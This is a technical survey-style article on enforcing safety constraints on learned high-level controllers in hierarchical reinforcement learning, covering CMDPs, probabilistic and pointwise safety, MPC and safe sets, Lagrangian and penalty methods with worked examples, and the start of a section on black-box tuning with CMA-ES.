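# Enforcing safety constraints on learned high-level controllers in hierarchical reinforcement learning

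## What is a hierarchical controller, and what would it mean for one to be safe?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning controls a machine with two programs that run at different speeds. The slower one, the high-level controller, decides what the machine should do over the next short while, such as which point to walk to or how fast to fly. The faster one, the low-level controller, turns that decision into motor torques or whatever else the hardware accepts. Robotics and aviation have long used layered control, but here the high-level controller, and sometimes the low-level one too, learns its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. A controller that scores well on average can still do something dangerous in a particular state, and an engineer's proof that the low level is safe may not cover the commands that a learned high level sends it.

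Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) set out the standard vocabulary in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step $t$, the learner observes the state $s_t$ of its surroundings, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward, a number that grades the result. Its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ slightly below one. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce.

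### Two levels and the commands between them

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, write the two-level arrangement down compactly. Every $k$ steps the high-level policy $\pi^h(g \mid s)$ picks a subgoal $g$, a nearby state for the machine to reach. At every step the low-level policy $\pi^l(a \mid s, g)$ picks an action. The two levels earn different rewards. The high level collects whatever the task paid out during the $k$ steps for which its $i$-th subgoal was in force,

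$$r^h_i=\sum_{t=ki}^{ki+k-1} r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

while the low level earns $-\lVert \phi(s)-g\rVert$, the negative distance to the subgoal. Here $\phi$ extracts from the full state the part that a subgoal refers to, for instance a position. Nothing in the low level's reward refers to the task itself. And between two subgoals the high level is idle: if an obstacle appears one step after a subgoal goes out, $k-1$ steps pass before the command can change.

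The high level can send several kinds of command. One is a subgoal, as in the main test by Gorbov and colleagues, where a simulated four-legged "ant" crossed a maze by walking to one nearby point after another. Another is a velocity. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that sends velocity commands to a small drone 100 times a second, and the drone's onboard controller tracks them. A four-legged robot's high level might choose a gait, switching from a walk to a trot, while the low level supplies the leg timing for each. A robot arm's high level might choose a skill from a library (grasp, lift, push). The command can also be a setting of the low-level controller itself. If the low level solves a small optimisation problem at every step, the high level can change the weights in that problem, how far ahead the low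 level looks, or how much clearance it keeps from obstacles.

In all of these, the machine follows the command only approximately. The difference between the command and the result is the tracking error. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) studies a drone whose high level receives position and velocity and chooses a thrust and a desired tilt. A simple feedback law then turns the drone towards that tilt. Turning takes time, and until the drone reaches the desired tilt, it accelerates in a direction the high level did not choose.

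### Three meanings of "safe"

Any definition of safety needs a set of allowed states, written $\mathcal C$ below. For a walking humanoid robot, Mestres and colleagues required a base height of at least 0.67 m, a sideways lean within 0.35 radians, a forward or backward lean within 0.5 radians, and a centre of pressure inside the area that the feet span. Their policy acts 50 times a second in ten-second episodes, so one episode has 500 steps. Safety could mean at least three different things over those 500 steps.

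The most common request concerns an average. Let $c(s,a)\ge 0$ be a cost, usually 1 at a step where the state lies outside $\mathcal C$ and 0 otherwise, so that the total cost of an episode counts its unsafe steps. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d ,$$

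where $d$ is the budget. In a hierarchical system the expectation runs over both policies together, so the cost belongs to the pair and neither level has a budget of its own unless the designer assigns one. Reward and cost both have to appear, because low cost alone is easy to get. In the C-shaped version of the ant maze, three established algorithms kept the average cost under 20 unsafe steps and never reached the goal; Gorbov and colleagues attribute the low cost mainly to an ant that stood still.

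A stricter request concerns the whole episode. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy as $(1-\delta)$-safe when

$$\mathbb P_\pi\big(s_t\in\mathcal C \text{ for all } t=0,\dots,T\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

With $\delta=0.025$, at most one episode in forty may contain any violation, however brief. This limit applies to episodes of length $T$, so a robot that runs many of them a day, with violations at the maximum allowed rate, will eventually violate the constraint.

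The strictest request is a pointwise constraint, one that must hold at every step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\mathbb P_\pi\big(c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\big)=1\quad\text{for every } t ,$$

with $\xi$ a fixed limit on, say, tilt or speed. No average enters, and a good step cannot pay for a bad one. Control engineers usually mean this when they call a system safe. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites an earlier survey from control and robotics that drew a broadly similar line between soft, probabilistic and hard constraints.

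A controller can satisfy one definition of safety and fail another. Suppose episodes last 500 steps and the CMDP allows an expected 25 unsafe steps per episode. One policy spends exactly 25 steps outside $\mathcal C$ in every episode. Another is safe throughout 95% of episodes and unsafe at every step of the other 5%. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both satisfy the CMDP, but the probability of a violation in an episode is 100% for the first policy and 5% for the second. Chen and colleagues point out that the CMDP accepts violations in every episode as long as the total stays within the threshold, which they consider unsuitable for tasks like driving, where one collision is too many.

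The average is still popular because it is practical. As Wachi and colleagues point out, expected total cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so algorithms that estimate and improve one can do the same for the other, typically through a penalty with an adjustable weight. The probability of an episode without violations doesn't have this form. Mestres and colleagues found that training on it directly tended to stall, possibly because the learner receives only one signal per episode, for whether the whole episode was safe. Stricter definitions also tend to reduce reward, since they rule out more policies.

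### From counting unsafe steps to bounding a probability

An average can nevertheless imply a probability, if the budget is small enough. Let $U_t$ be 1 when $s_t\notin\mathcal C$ and 0 otherwise. The union bound, which holds that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances, gives

$$\mathbb P\Big(\bigcup_{t=0}^{T}\{s_t\notin\mathcal C\}\Big)\ \le\ \sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb P(s_t\notin\mathcal C)\ =\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}U_t\Big].$$

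The right-hand side is the expected number of unsafe steps. Every episode with a violation contains at least one unsafe step, so there cannot be more of these episodes than unsafe steps. For example, if a policy averages 0.025 unsafe steps per episode, a thousand episodes contain about 25 unsafe steps, so at most about 25 episodes have a violation. Rabiei and colleagues use this argument. They set the budget equal to $\delta$ and obtain a $(1-\delta)$-safe policy in a simplified model where the drone reaches its commanded tilt instantly.

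With a budget of 25 per episode, the same inequality only bounds the probability at 25, which is true of every policy. Any budget of one or more has this problem, and benchmarks normally use budgets that large. *SGPC* (2026), an algorithm paper, uses a default limit of 25 in episodes of up to 1,000 steps and also tests limits of 15 and 5. Gorbov and colleagues allow 25 unsafe steps in a C-shaped maze and 200 in a W-shaped one. Their method averaged 15.2 and 183 respectively, so in the W-shaped maze the ant met its safety constraint even though it was unsafe for over a third of a 500-step episode on average. An unsafe step there means walking too close to a wall, which is mild, but the same limit would be unacceptable if it meant hitting a person.

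The implication runs one way only. Suppose a policy leaves $\mathcal C$ in 2.5% of episodes and then stays outside for 400 steps. It is $(1-0.025)$-safe, yet its expected cost is 10, four hundred times the budget of 0.025. The small budget therefore excludes policies that the probability constraint would admit, and some return may go with them. Chen and colleagues bound the loss. If $P^\star$ is the best return under the probability constraint and $\hat P^\star$ the best under the matching budget, then

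$$\hat P^\star\ \le\ P^\star\ \le\ \hat P^\star+\hat\lambda^\star\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

provided the class of policies is rich enough to represent any behaviour. The multiplier $\hat\lambda^\star$ measures how much return the constraint costs at the margin, so the loss is small where safety is cheap and can be large where it is expensive. At $\delta=0$ the gap closes, since a nonnegative cost that averages zero is zero in every episode, except with probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) takes that route and gives ten established algorithms a budget of zero in order to aim at almost-sure safety. Setting the target is the easy part, because a learner estimates its cost from a finite number of episodes and cannot tell an expected cost of zero from a very small one.

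One implementation detail that can undo the argument is dividing the cost by the length of the episode. In their drone experiment, Rabiei and colleagues compare 0.025 with the cost *per step*, but their theorem requires the cost per episode. In a 500-step episode, that would allow 12.5 unsafe steps, so the union bound again gives no guarantee. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) had already pointed out that spending a fraction $1-\delta$ of the time in the allowed set is necessary but not sufficient for $(1-\delta)$-safety. The evidence for the drone's safety is therefore the test, which found no failures in 100 random starts for all but the slower and poorly damped low-level controllers. That is decent evidence, though a policy that fails 3% of the time would pass such a test about once in twenty attempts.

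Discounting also weakens the guarantee. With the factor of 0.994 from the same experiment, an unsafe step 500 steps into an episode adds only about 0.05 to the total, so a discounted budget of 0.025 bounds the probability of a violation by roughly one half. For a cost function of their own design, Mestres and colleagues show that discounting lowers the guarantee from $1-\delta$ by at most $\delta T(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma^T)$, which vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches one. Designers can compensate for this loss.

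### Safe sets, MPC and recursive feasibility

Pointwise guarantees need a different kind of reasoning, because a state can satisfy the constraints even when a later violation is unavoidable. A car that travels towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² needs $v^2/2a = 25$ m to stop. At 24 m from the wall, it has not yet violated any constraint, but braking can no longer prevent a collision.

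A safe set is a subset $\mathcal S$ of the allowed set $\mathcal C$ such that from every state in $\mathcal S$ some permitted action leads back into $\mathcal S$, so the system can stay within its constraints for ever. For the car, it contains the states whose distance to the wall is at least $v^2/2a$. Much of the reinforcement-learning literature, including the work of Chen, Mestres and Rabiei, uses "safe set" for $\mathcal C$ itself. Rabiei's drone, for example, must keep its horizontal position at or below 9, and its goal lies at exactly 9. A drone at 8.9 that is moving fast towards the limit is in the allowed set but outside any true safe set. The safe set also depends on the low level, because the drone has to tilt back before it can slow down, and the longer that takes, the smaller the set is. Under unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, it is generally impossible to guarantee safety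 for ever, so Rabiei and colleagues guarantee it only with some probability over a finite horizon.

Model predictive control (MPC) is the standard way of building constraints into a controller. At each step the controller uses a model $f$ of the machine to plan $N$ steps ahead:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_j,u_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{j+1}=f(x_j,u_j),\quad x_j\in\mathcal C ,$$

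where $\ell$ scores each planned state and action. It applies the first action $u_0$, discards the rest, observes the new state and plans again. This guarantees nothing if the planner looks too short a distance ahead. Give the car a one-second horizon. At 24 m from the wall, a plan to carry on at full speed ends 4 m short of it and satisfies every constraint. A moment later no plan does, and the controller has no answer at all.

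Recursive feasibility rules this out. It means that if the problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step. Designers usually ensure it by also requiring every plan to end in a safe set, $x_N\in\mathcal S$. With this constraint, the car has no valid plan from 24 m, but from 26 m it has one and will still have one at each later step. This is because the controller can take the old plan, drop the action it has already applied and add one that keeps the final state inside $\mathcal S$. The new plan may be poor, but it satisfies the constraints. This argument assumes that the model is correct and that nothing in the problem except the state changes between steps.

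### Tuning from scores, and four places to put safety

Many high-level controllers can be described by a list of numbers $\theta$, such as the weights of a small network, a table of speeds, or a few thresholds. Black-box tuning chooses these numbers using only the scores of whole trials. It runs the system with different values of $\theta$, records a score for each, and keeps those that score well. Evolution strategies, which perturb the parameters at random and move towards the better perturbations, are a common example. Black-box tuning requires no model or gradient, and it works with any low-level controller, including closed-source commercial software. But because each trial is reduced to a single score, a brief excursion outside $\mathcal C$ may be indistinguishable from a slightly slower run.

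A designer can build safety into such a system in four places, each with different guarantees. The first is the objective, through a penalty on unsafe behaviour or a CMDP budget. This gives at most a guarantee about average behaviour, and only for the policy that learning eventually reaches. The guarantee extends to single episodes only when the budget is well below one.

The tuning procedure can also enforce the constraint by restricting which parameters the tuner may try, so that every trial, including the early ones, meets the constraint with high probability. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that guarantee safety only after convergence from those that also guarantee it during training. This distinction matters a great deal for a robot that learns on real hardware but hardly matters for one that learns in simulation.

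Safety constraints can also apply to the commands that the high level sends to the low level. A check between the levels can reject a subgoal behind a wall or cap a commanded speed, and it can guarantee that every command stays within limits, whatever the high level has learned. It is harder to guarantee that the machine itself stays within limits. Rabiei and colleagues note that a designer can project a drone's desired tilt onto a permitted range, but the actual tilt may still leave that range. A guarantee about the machine therefore also requires a bound on the tracking error, which is the difference between the commanded and actual values.

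The last place to enforce safety is the action, where a safety filter checks what the low level is about to do and overrides it if necessary. Only the machine comes after this point, so a pointwise guarantee about physical states is most direct here. Such a guarantee requires a model and a safe set, and Rabiei and colleagues consider it difficult to construct valid filters for complex, high-dimensional machines with limited actuators. Gorbov and colleagues target both the command and the action, using one learned model to grade subgoals and another to predict where the low level's actions will lead. However, both models act through the training losses and neither blocks a command or an action at run time, so the method can offer only the kind of guarantee available from a training objective.

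## Does a safety term in the objective guarantee anything?

A safety term can limit average cost, but only for a policy at or near the optimum. In its simplest form the designer picks a fixed weight $\lambda\ge 0$ and replaces the reward $r$ with $r-\lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost of an unsafe step. The learner then maximises

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi),$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of an episode and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can do this, because only the reward has changed.

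### What the penalty promises at its optimum

Let $\pi_\lambda$ be a policy that maximises the penalised objective. No policy with the same expected cost or less can have a higher return, because its penalised score would then be higher too. So $\pi_\lambda$ solves a CMDP with budget $J_c(\pi_\lambda)$, but the designer did not choose this budget and learns it only afterwards.

The weight also puts a ceiling on the cost. If some policy $\pi_0$ has no cost at all, $\pi_\lambda$ must score at least as well as $\pi_0$, and rearranging gives

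$$J_c(\pi_\lambda)\ \le\ \frac{J_r(\pi_\lambda)-J_r(\pi_0)}{\lambda}.$$

The numerator is the return that would be lost under complete safety. Setting $\lambda$ to forty times that loss is enough to bring the expected cost down to 0.025, where the union bound gives a useful probability.

For a policy that has not converged, the ceiling rises by $\varepsilon/\lambda$, where $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the policy's penalised score and the best possible one. Nobody can observe $\varepsilon$ during training. Early on, it is very large because each unsafe step lowers the score by $\lambda$, so the ceiling is too high to be useful.

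The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight instead of fixing it. It starts from a CMDP with budget $d$ and looks for

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ \mathcal L(\pi,\lambda),\qquad \mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and updating the weight, now called the multiplier, by

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\big),$$

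where $\hat J_c$ is the cost measured in recent episodes and $\eta$ is a step size. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) is a well-known version for deep reinforcement learning, and Rabiei and colleagues trained their drone's high-level policy in this way. If the policy and the multiplier both come to rest, the policy meets the budget, because otherwise $\lambda$ would still be rising. Until then there is no such promise. The multiplier goes up only when the measured cost is over budget, so if it starts too low, the method needs violations in order to find the right value.

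### Ice in one start out of a hundred

Suppose a high-level controller chooses a robot's speed at the start of each trip, when the ground is dry 99% of the time and icy 1% of the time. A fast command gives a reward of 10 and a slow one gives 9, but a fast command on ice also causes a crash, which subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward.

| Policy | Average reward | Crash rate | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
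| Fast everywhere | 10 | 1% | $10-0.01\lambda$ |
| Slow on ice only | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 |
| Slow everywhere | 9 | 0 | 9 |

A controller that can detect ice should slow down on it as soon as $\lambda$ exceeds 1. A controller that can't detect ice can only choose between the first and last rows, and it goes fast everywhere until $\lambda$ exceeds 100. If only one start in 10,000 had ice, that threshold would be 10,000. The right weight therefore depends on how rare the dangerous condition is and on what the controller can observe, and the designer may not know either of these. Missing information is a particular risk in hierarchical systems because the high level often works from a simplified state, such as a drone's position and velocity without its tilt.

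Even a controller that can detect ice may crash on it if training stops early. At $\lambda=2$, going fast everywhere scores 9.98 and the optimum is 9.99, so a learner within 0.1% of the best possible score may crash in every icy start. Raising $\lambda$ to 50 widens the gap to 0.49, which is a good practical reason to set the penalty well above its theoretical minimum. The higher weight makes no difference for the controller that cannot detect ice.

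Replacing the penalty with a constraint of "at most 1% crashes" makes matters worse. A policy that always goes fast meets the constraint, even though it crashes in every icy start, because only 1% of starts are icy. Even a controller that detects ice should ignore the ice under this constraint, because going fast everywhere earns an average reward of 10, while slowing down on ice earns 9.99. With a limit of 0.5%, the best policy slows down in half of the icy starts. The constraint averages over starting conditions, so a policy can meet it while always crashing in a small group of starts, as long as the large majority are safe. The designer could set a separate limit for icy starts, but would first have to realise that ice matters.

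### Two actions that no weight can combine

The 0.5% limit also reveals a separate problem, which is easier to see in an example with one state and two actions. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the safe action has 0 for both, and the average cost can be at most 0.5. If the policy takes the risky action with probability $q$, its average reward and cost are both $q$, so the best permitted policy has $q=0.5$.

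The penalised objective is $q(1-\lambda)$, where $q$ is the probability of taking the risky action and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. If $\lambda<1$, the optimal policy always takes the risky action, which breaks the constraint. If $\lambda>1$, the optimal policy never takes it, which leaves the whole budget unused. At $\lambda=1$, every value of $q$ scores zero, so the desired policy is optimal, but so is the policy that always takes the risky action.

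*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives a nearly identical example, in which the best policy takes a failing action 10% of the time and only a penalty of exactly 10 makes it optimal, in a tie with every other policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial one. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place, $R_0$, which it has to pass through to move between them. The robot can solve this by tossing a coin between the two available moves at every step, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place. But if the designer instead sets a reward of 1 for each step in $R_0$ and rewards of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for steps in the two regions, no choice of weights guarantees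 that an optimal policy meets the requirement. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to $R_0$ as often as it can. If the larger weight is above 1, the robot stays in that region. If both equal 1, every place gives the same reward and every policy is optimal.

### Why a zero duality gap does not contradict this

Two years earlier, the same four researchers had proved a result that seems to contradict this. For each $\lambda$, let $D(\lambda)=\max_\pi \mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)$. A policy within the budget has $J_c\le d$, so the second term of $\mathcal L$ cannot lower its score, and $D(\lambda)$ is never below $P^\star$, the best return within the budget. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of $D$ and $P^\star$. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that this gap is zero for a CMDP if the rewards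 are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition).

The result is not obvious, because the return is not a concave function of the policy. The proof represents each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Return and cost are both linear in this measure, and a weighted average of two occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some policy. The CMDP can therefore be written as a linear program, which has no duality gap.

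In the two-action problem, $D(\lambda)=\max(1-\lambda,0)+\lambda/2$. Its minimum, at $\lambda=1$, is 0.5, which is also the best permitted return. The theorem therefore holds in this example even though no weight works, because it concerns the best *value*, whereas a learner needs a *policy*. Every optimal policy of the CMDP maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but a policy that maximises the Lagrangian may be suboptimal for the CMDP or even violate its constraints. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect this to be common. For any fixed weights, some deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian, but the optimal policy of a CMDP often has to be random. When it does, the two policies tie for the maximum of the Lagrangian at the best multiplier.

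The zero gap also depends on the policy class. If the controller in the two-action problem cannot randomise, its best return within the budget is 0, while the lowest value of $D$ is still 0.5. A tuned table of speeds is a controller that cannot randomise. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives a similar one-dimensional example in which each fixed coefficient leads to either a violation or needless caution.

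Paternain and colleagues bound the loss when the policy comes from a restricted family. The bound is proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how closely the family can imitate an arbitrary policy in the worst state, on a scale from 0 to 2. A large neural network with the right inputs may achieve a small $\epsilon$. A controller that cannot detect ice must act the same on ice and on dry ground, so it cannot get $\epsilon$ below 1 when imitating a policy that slows down only on ice, and the bound becomes useless. In their experiment, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they merged neighbouring map squares so that the policy could not tell them apart, the loss grew, and with the coarsest map the agent never learned to complete the task. They also concede that most networks in the literature output only the mean of a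 distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a network cannot split its choices evenly between "fast" and "slow" without often choosing something in between.

Uncertainty about the machine's dynamics can also reopen the duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the policy must satisfy its constraint for a whole range of transition probabilities. In this example, the gap is positive unless the range shrinks to a single value. This matters for any controller transferred from a simulator to hardware.

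### What state augmentation repairs

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a remedy that makes the multiplier part of the state. During training, the learner trains with many values of $\lambda$ and acquires a policy $\pi(a\mid s,\lambda)$ that is optimal for each. During operation, the controller keeps updating $\lambda$ from the costs it incurs, using the same rule as the Lagrangian method. The multiplier is never fixed, and the controller continues to switch between policies.

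In the two-action problem with $\eta=0.1$ and one update per action, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 each time the controller takes the risky action, so it tracks how far the accumulated cost has exceeded the limit. After about twenty risky actions it reaches 1. From then on the controller alternates between risky and safe actions, and the long-run average cost is 0.5. The sequence of actions satisfies the constraint, even though none of the individual policies the controller uses is the right one.

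Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the long-run averages meet the constraints, and that the return comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds how far a single step can be from its target. The theorem assumes that some policy meets the constraints with a margin. In a harder version of the monitoring task, with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the robot's time, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. A smaller $\eta$ brings the return closer to the optimum but lengthens the initial period in which the controller violates the constraints. With $\eta=0.01$, the controller above would take about two hundred risky actions before its first safe one.

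The repaired guarantee still applies only to averages. In the icy-ground example with a limit of 0.5%, a controller that can detect ice is careful on it after a crash, when $\lambda$ is high. Each trip without a crash lowers $\lambda$ slightly, and once $\lambda$ falls below 1, the controller goes fast on ice again. It crashes in about half of the icy starts, which the constraint allows.

Another kind of augmentation targets individual episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so that the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes this method as setting the reward to minus infinity once the budget is spent, with the aim of satisfying the constraint almost surely. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*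 (2023) similarly tracks the cost so far and penalises the reward when that cost exceeds the limit. In a benchmark where a simulated car drives to a goal, *Saute RL* reports an average safety cost of 0.22 during training, compared with 16.65 for a standard Lagrangian method with similar task results. At least 99% of its episodes had no cost, so the remaining 1% or less must have averaged 22 or more, which means that failures became rare but were about as severe as before.

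### When a finite penalty is exact

If the constraint is never to fail, the budget is zero, and Slater's condition cannot hold because no policy has a cost below zero. Massiani and colleagues prove by another route that a fixed, finite penalty is then enough. Above a threshold $p^\star$, every optimal policy of the penalised problem avoids failure for ever from any state in the largest safe set, and also has the best return of all policies that do so. Larger penalties keep both properties. In discrete time,

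$$p^\star=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right].$$

Here $T_f$ is the longest time the system can take to fail after leaving the safe set, and $R_U$ is the highest reward per step available during that time. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for a step that leaves the safe set, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for a step that enters it or stays in it, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of an optimal safe policy from any state in the set. After discounting, the penalty has to exceed all the reward the system could collect before it fails.

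Because of discounting, the penalty $p^\star$ grows rapidly with the time that failure can take. With rewards between 0 and 1, $V_{\min}=0$ and $\gamma=0.99$, $p^\star$ is about 177 if failure takes at most 100 steps and about 15,000 if it can take 500. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure inevitable. For a robot that can stagger for a long time before it falls, this would be the loss of balance. The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. In their simulation of a satellite that had to stay in orbit, any positive penalty was enough when the reward was 1 at the target state and 0 elsewhere. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right height at any speed, a penalty of 111 was needed.

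The result requires deterministic dynamics, an upper bound on the time to failure, and a policy that is optimal in every state, which presupposes that the policy can tell the states apart. The two-action problem shows that the result doesn't extend to a non-zero budget. According to Massiani and colleagues, it is an open question whether any finite penalty is enough for a neural network, because the network's behaviour in safe states is no longer independent of its behaviour in unsafe ones. Their threshold also assumes that some policy has zero risk. If even a slow robot sometimes slips, no such policy exists, and a very large penalty may teach the robot to stand still.

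The shape of the penalty also matters. If a designer penalises only the excess over the budget, the objective for the two-action problem is $q-\rho\max(0,q-0.5)$. For any $\rho>1$ the optimum is exactly $q=0.5$, so a finite weight works. Squaring the excess removes the corner and moves the optimum to $q=0.5+1/(2\rho)$, which is over budget for every finite $\rho$. *CSPO* (2026) explains that, in general, smooth penalties usually become exact only as the weight goes to infinity, and only some penalties with a corner are exact at a finite weight, under further conditions. It adds that large weights can make gradient estimates noisier and policies too cautious. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) gives an approximate guarantee for a quadratic penalty, but the weight depends on the desired accuracy and on the optimal multiplier, which is unknown at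 the start.

In practice, the designer must also compute the excess from the average over many trials. If it is computed separately for each one-action trial, a risky trial always has an excess of 0.5 and a safe one has none, so the penalty is again proportional to $q$ and the problem returns.

### Multipliers during training

The two-action problem also shows why multipliers oscillate. Let $q$ follow the gradient of $q(1-\lambda)$ at rate $\alpha$ while $\lambda$ follows the excess cost at rate $\eta$. Then $\dot q=\alpha(1-\lambda)$ and $\dot\lambda=\eta(q-0.5)$, and together

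$$\ddot q=-\alpha\eta\,(q-0.5).$$

This is the equation of a frictionless spring. As long as $q$ stays between 0 and 1, $q$ oscillates around 0.5 forever, and the policy is over budget half the time.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised the usual multiplier update as integral control, which reacts only to accumulated error. They added a term proportional to the current excess and another for its rate of change, as in a PID controller. In the spring equation, the proportional term acts as friction, and $q$ settles at 0.5. An augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty to the multiplier term, has much the same effect. A damped method can therefore find the right mixture in this small problem, even though no fixed weight identifies it.

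Training is less reliable with large networks, partly because the policy takes time to respond to changes in the multipliers. In the monitoring task, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a standard method that updated the policy and multipliers together. One multiplier passed its threshold after about 382,000 rounds of training, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, so the policy later overcorrected.

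The most systematic recent evidence comes from *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025). They compared the usual multiplier update with a PID version and with a fixed weight chosen for each limit from a sweep of 25 values. They tested each method on eight simulated tasks at two cost limits each, with ten training runs per combination of task, limit and method. At the end of training, average cost was over the limit in 4 of the 16 settings with the usual update and in 7 with each of the other two methods. Several overshoots were tiny, such as 25.35 against a limit of 25. The worst relative to its limit was a PID result of 27.47 against a limit of 10. The test was not entirely fair to PID, since Spoor and colleagues used a single PID configuration with the rate-of-change term switched off.

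Individual runs varied more than the averages suggest. In one task with a limit of 400, the fixed weight gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread this wide means at least one run exceeded 400. An engineer normally deploys one trained policy, not the average of ten, so a method that meets the limit on average may still produce a controller that exceeds it. Spoor and colleagues suggest that training with a stricter limit than the required one may be worthwhile. That seems sensible, although the method does not specify how much stricter the limit should be.

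Two papers from 2026 try to reduce the oscillation further. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports less oscillation in simulation. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) finds that an augmented Lagrangian steadies the multiplier and reaches the safety threshold sooner. Each paper's results are for its own method and concern how smoothly training proceeds. Neither method turns a limit on average cost into a limit for each state.

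A designer could give every state its own multiplier, so that ice carries a high penalty and dry ground a low one. With many states, a second neural network has to supply the multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this makes the oscillation worse, and that the network may also penalise safe states near a hazard. The paper describes stable training under state-wise constraints as a challenge that earlier work had left open, and adds a quadratic penalty to stabilise training.

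## What is lost when the high-level controller is tuned as a black box?

Black-box tuning loses information about where a safety problem lies. A method that gives each state its own multiplier needs the safety cost of each step, but a black-box tuner receives only one number per trial. That number can show that a set of parameters did badly, but not in which state, when or by how much. Two standard tuning algorithms also make limited use of the number's size, so a huge penalty may have no more effect than a moderate one.

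### How two algorithms learn from whole-trial scores

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws random variations on its current best guess from a normal distribution with mean $m$, step size $\sigma$ and covariance matrix $C$, which determines the directions in which they spread. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw $M$ parameter vectors $\theta_i=m+\sigma y_i$, where $y_i\sim\mathcal N(0,C)$.
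2. Run the system with each $\theta_i$ for a whole episode and record the total score $R_i$.
3. Sort the vectors by score, keep the best half, and move the mean towards them:
$$m\leftarrow m+\sigma\sum_{i=1}^{M/2}w_i\,y_{(i)},$$
where $y_{(i)}$ is the variation with the $i$-th best score. The weights $w_i$ are positive, add up to one and favour the best trials.
4. Stretch the distribution along the variations that did well, with a small learning rate $a$:
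$$C\leftarrow(1-a)\,C+a\sum_{i=1}^{M/2}w_i\,y_{(i)}y_{(i)}^{\top}.$$

The full algorithm also tracks the path of the mean over several rounds. It increases $\sigma$ when successive moves point the same way and reduces it when they cancel out. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten would change nothing.

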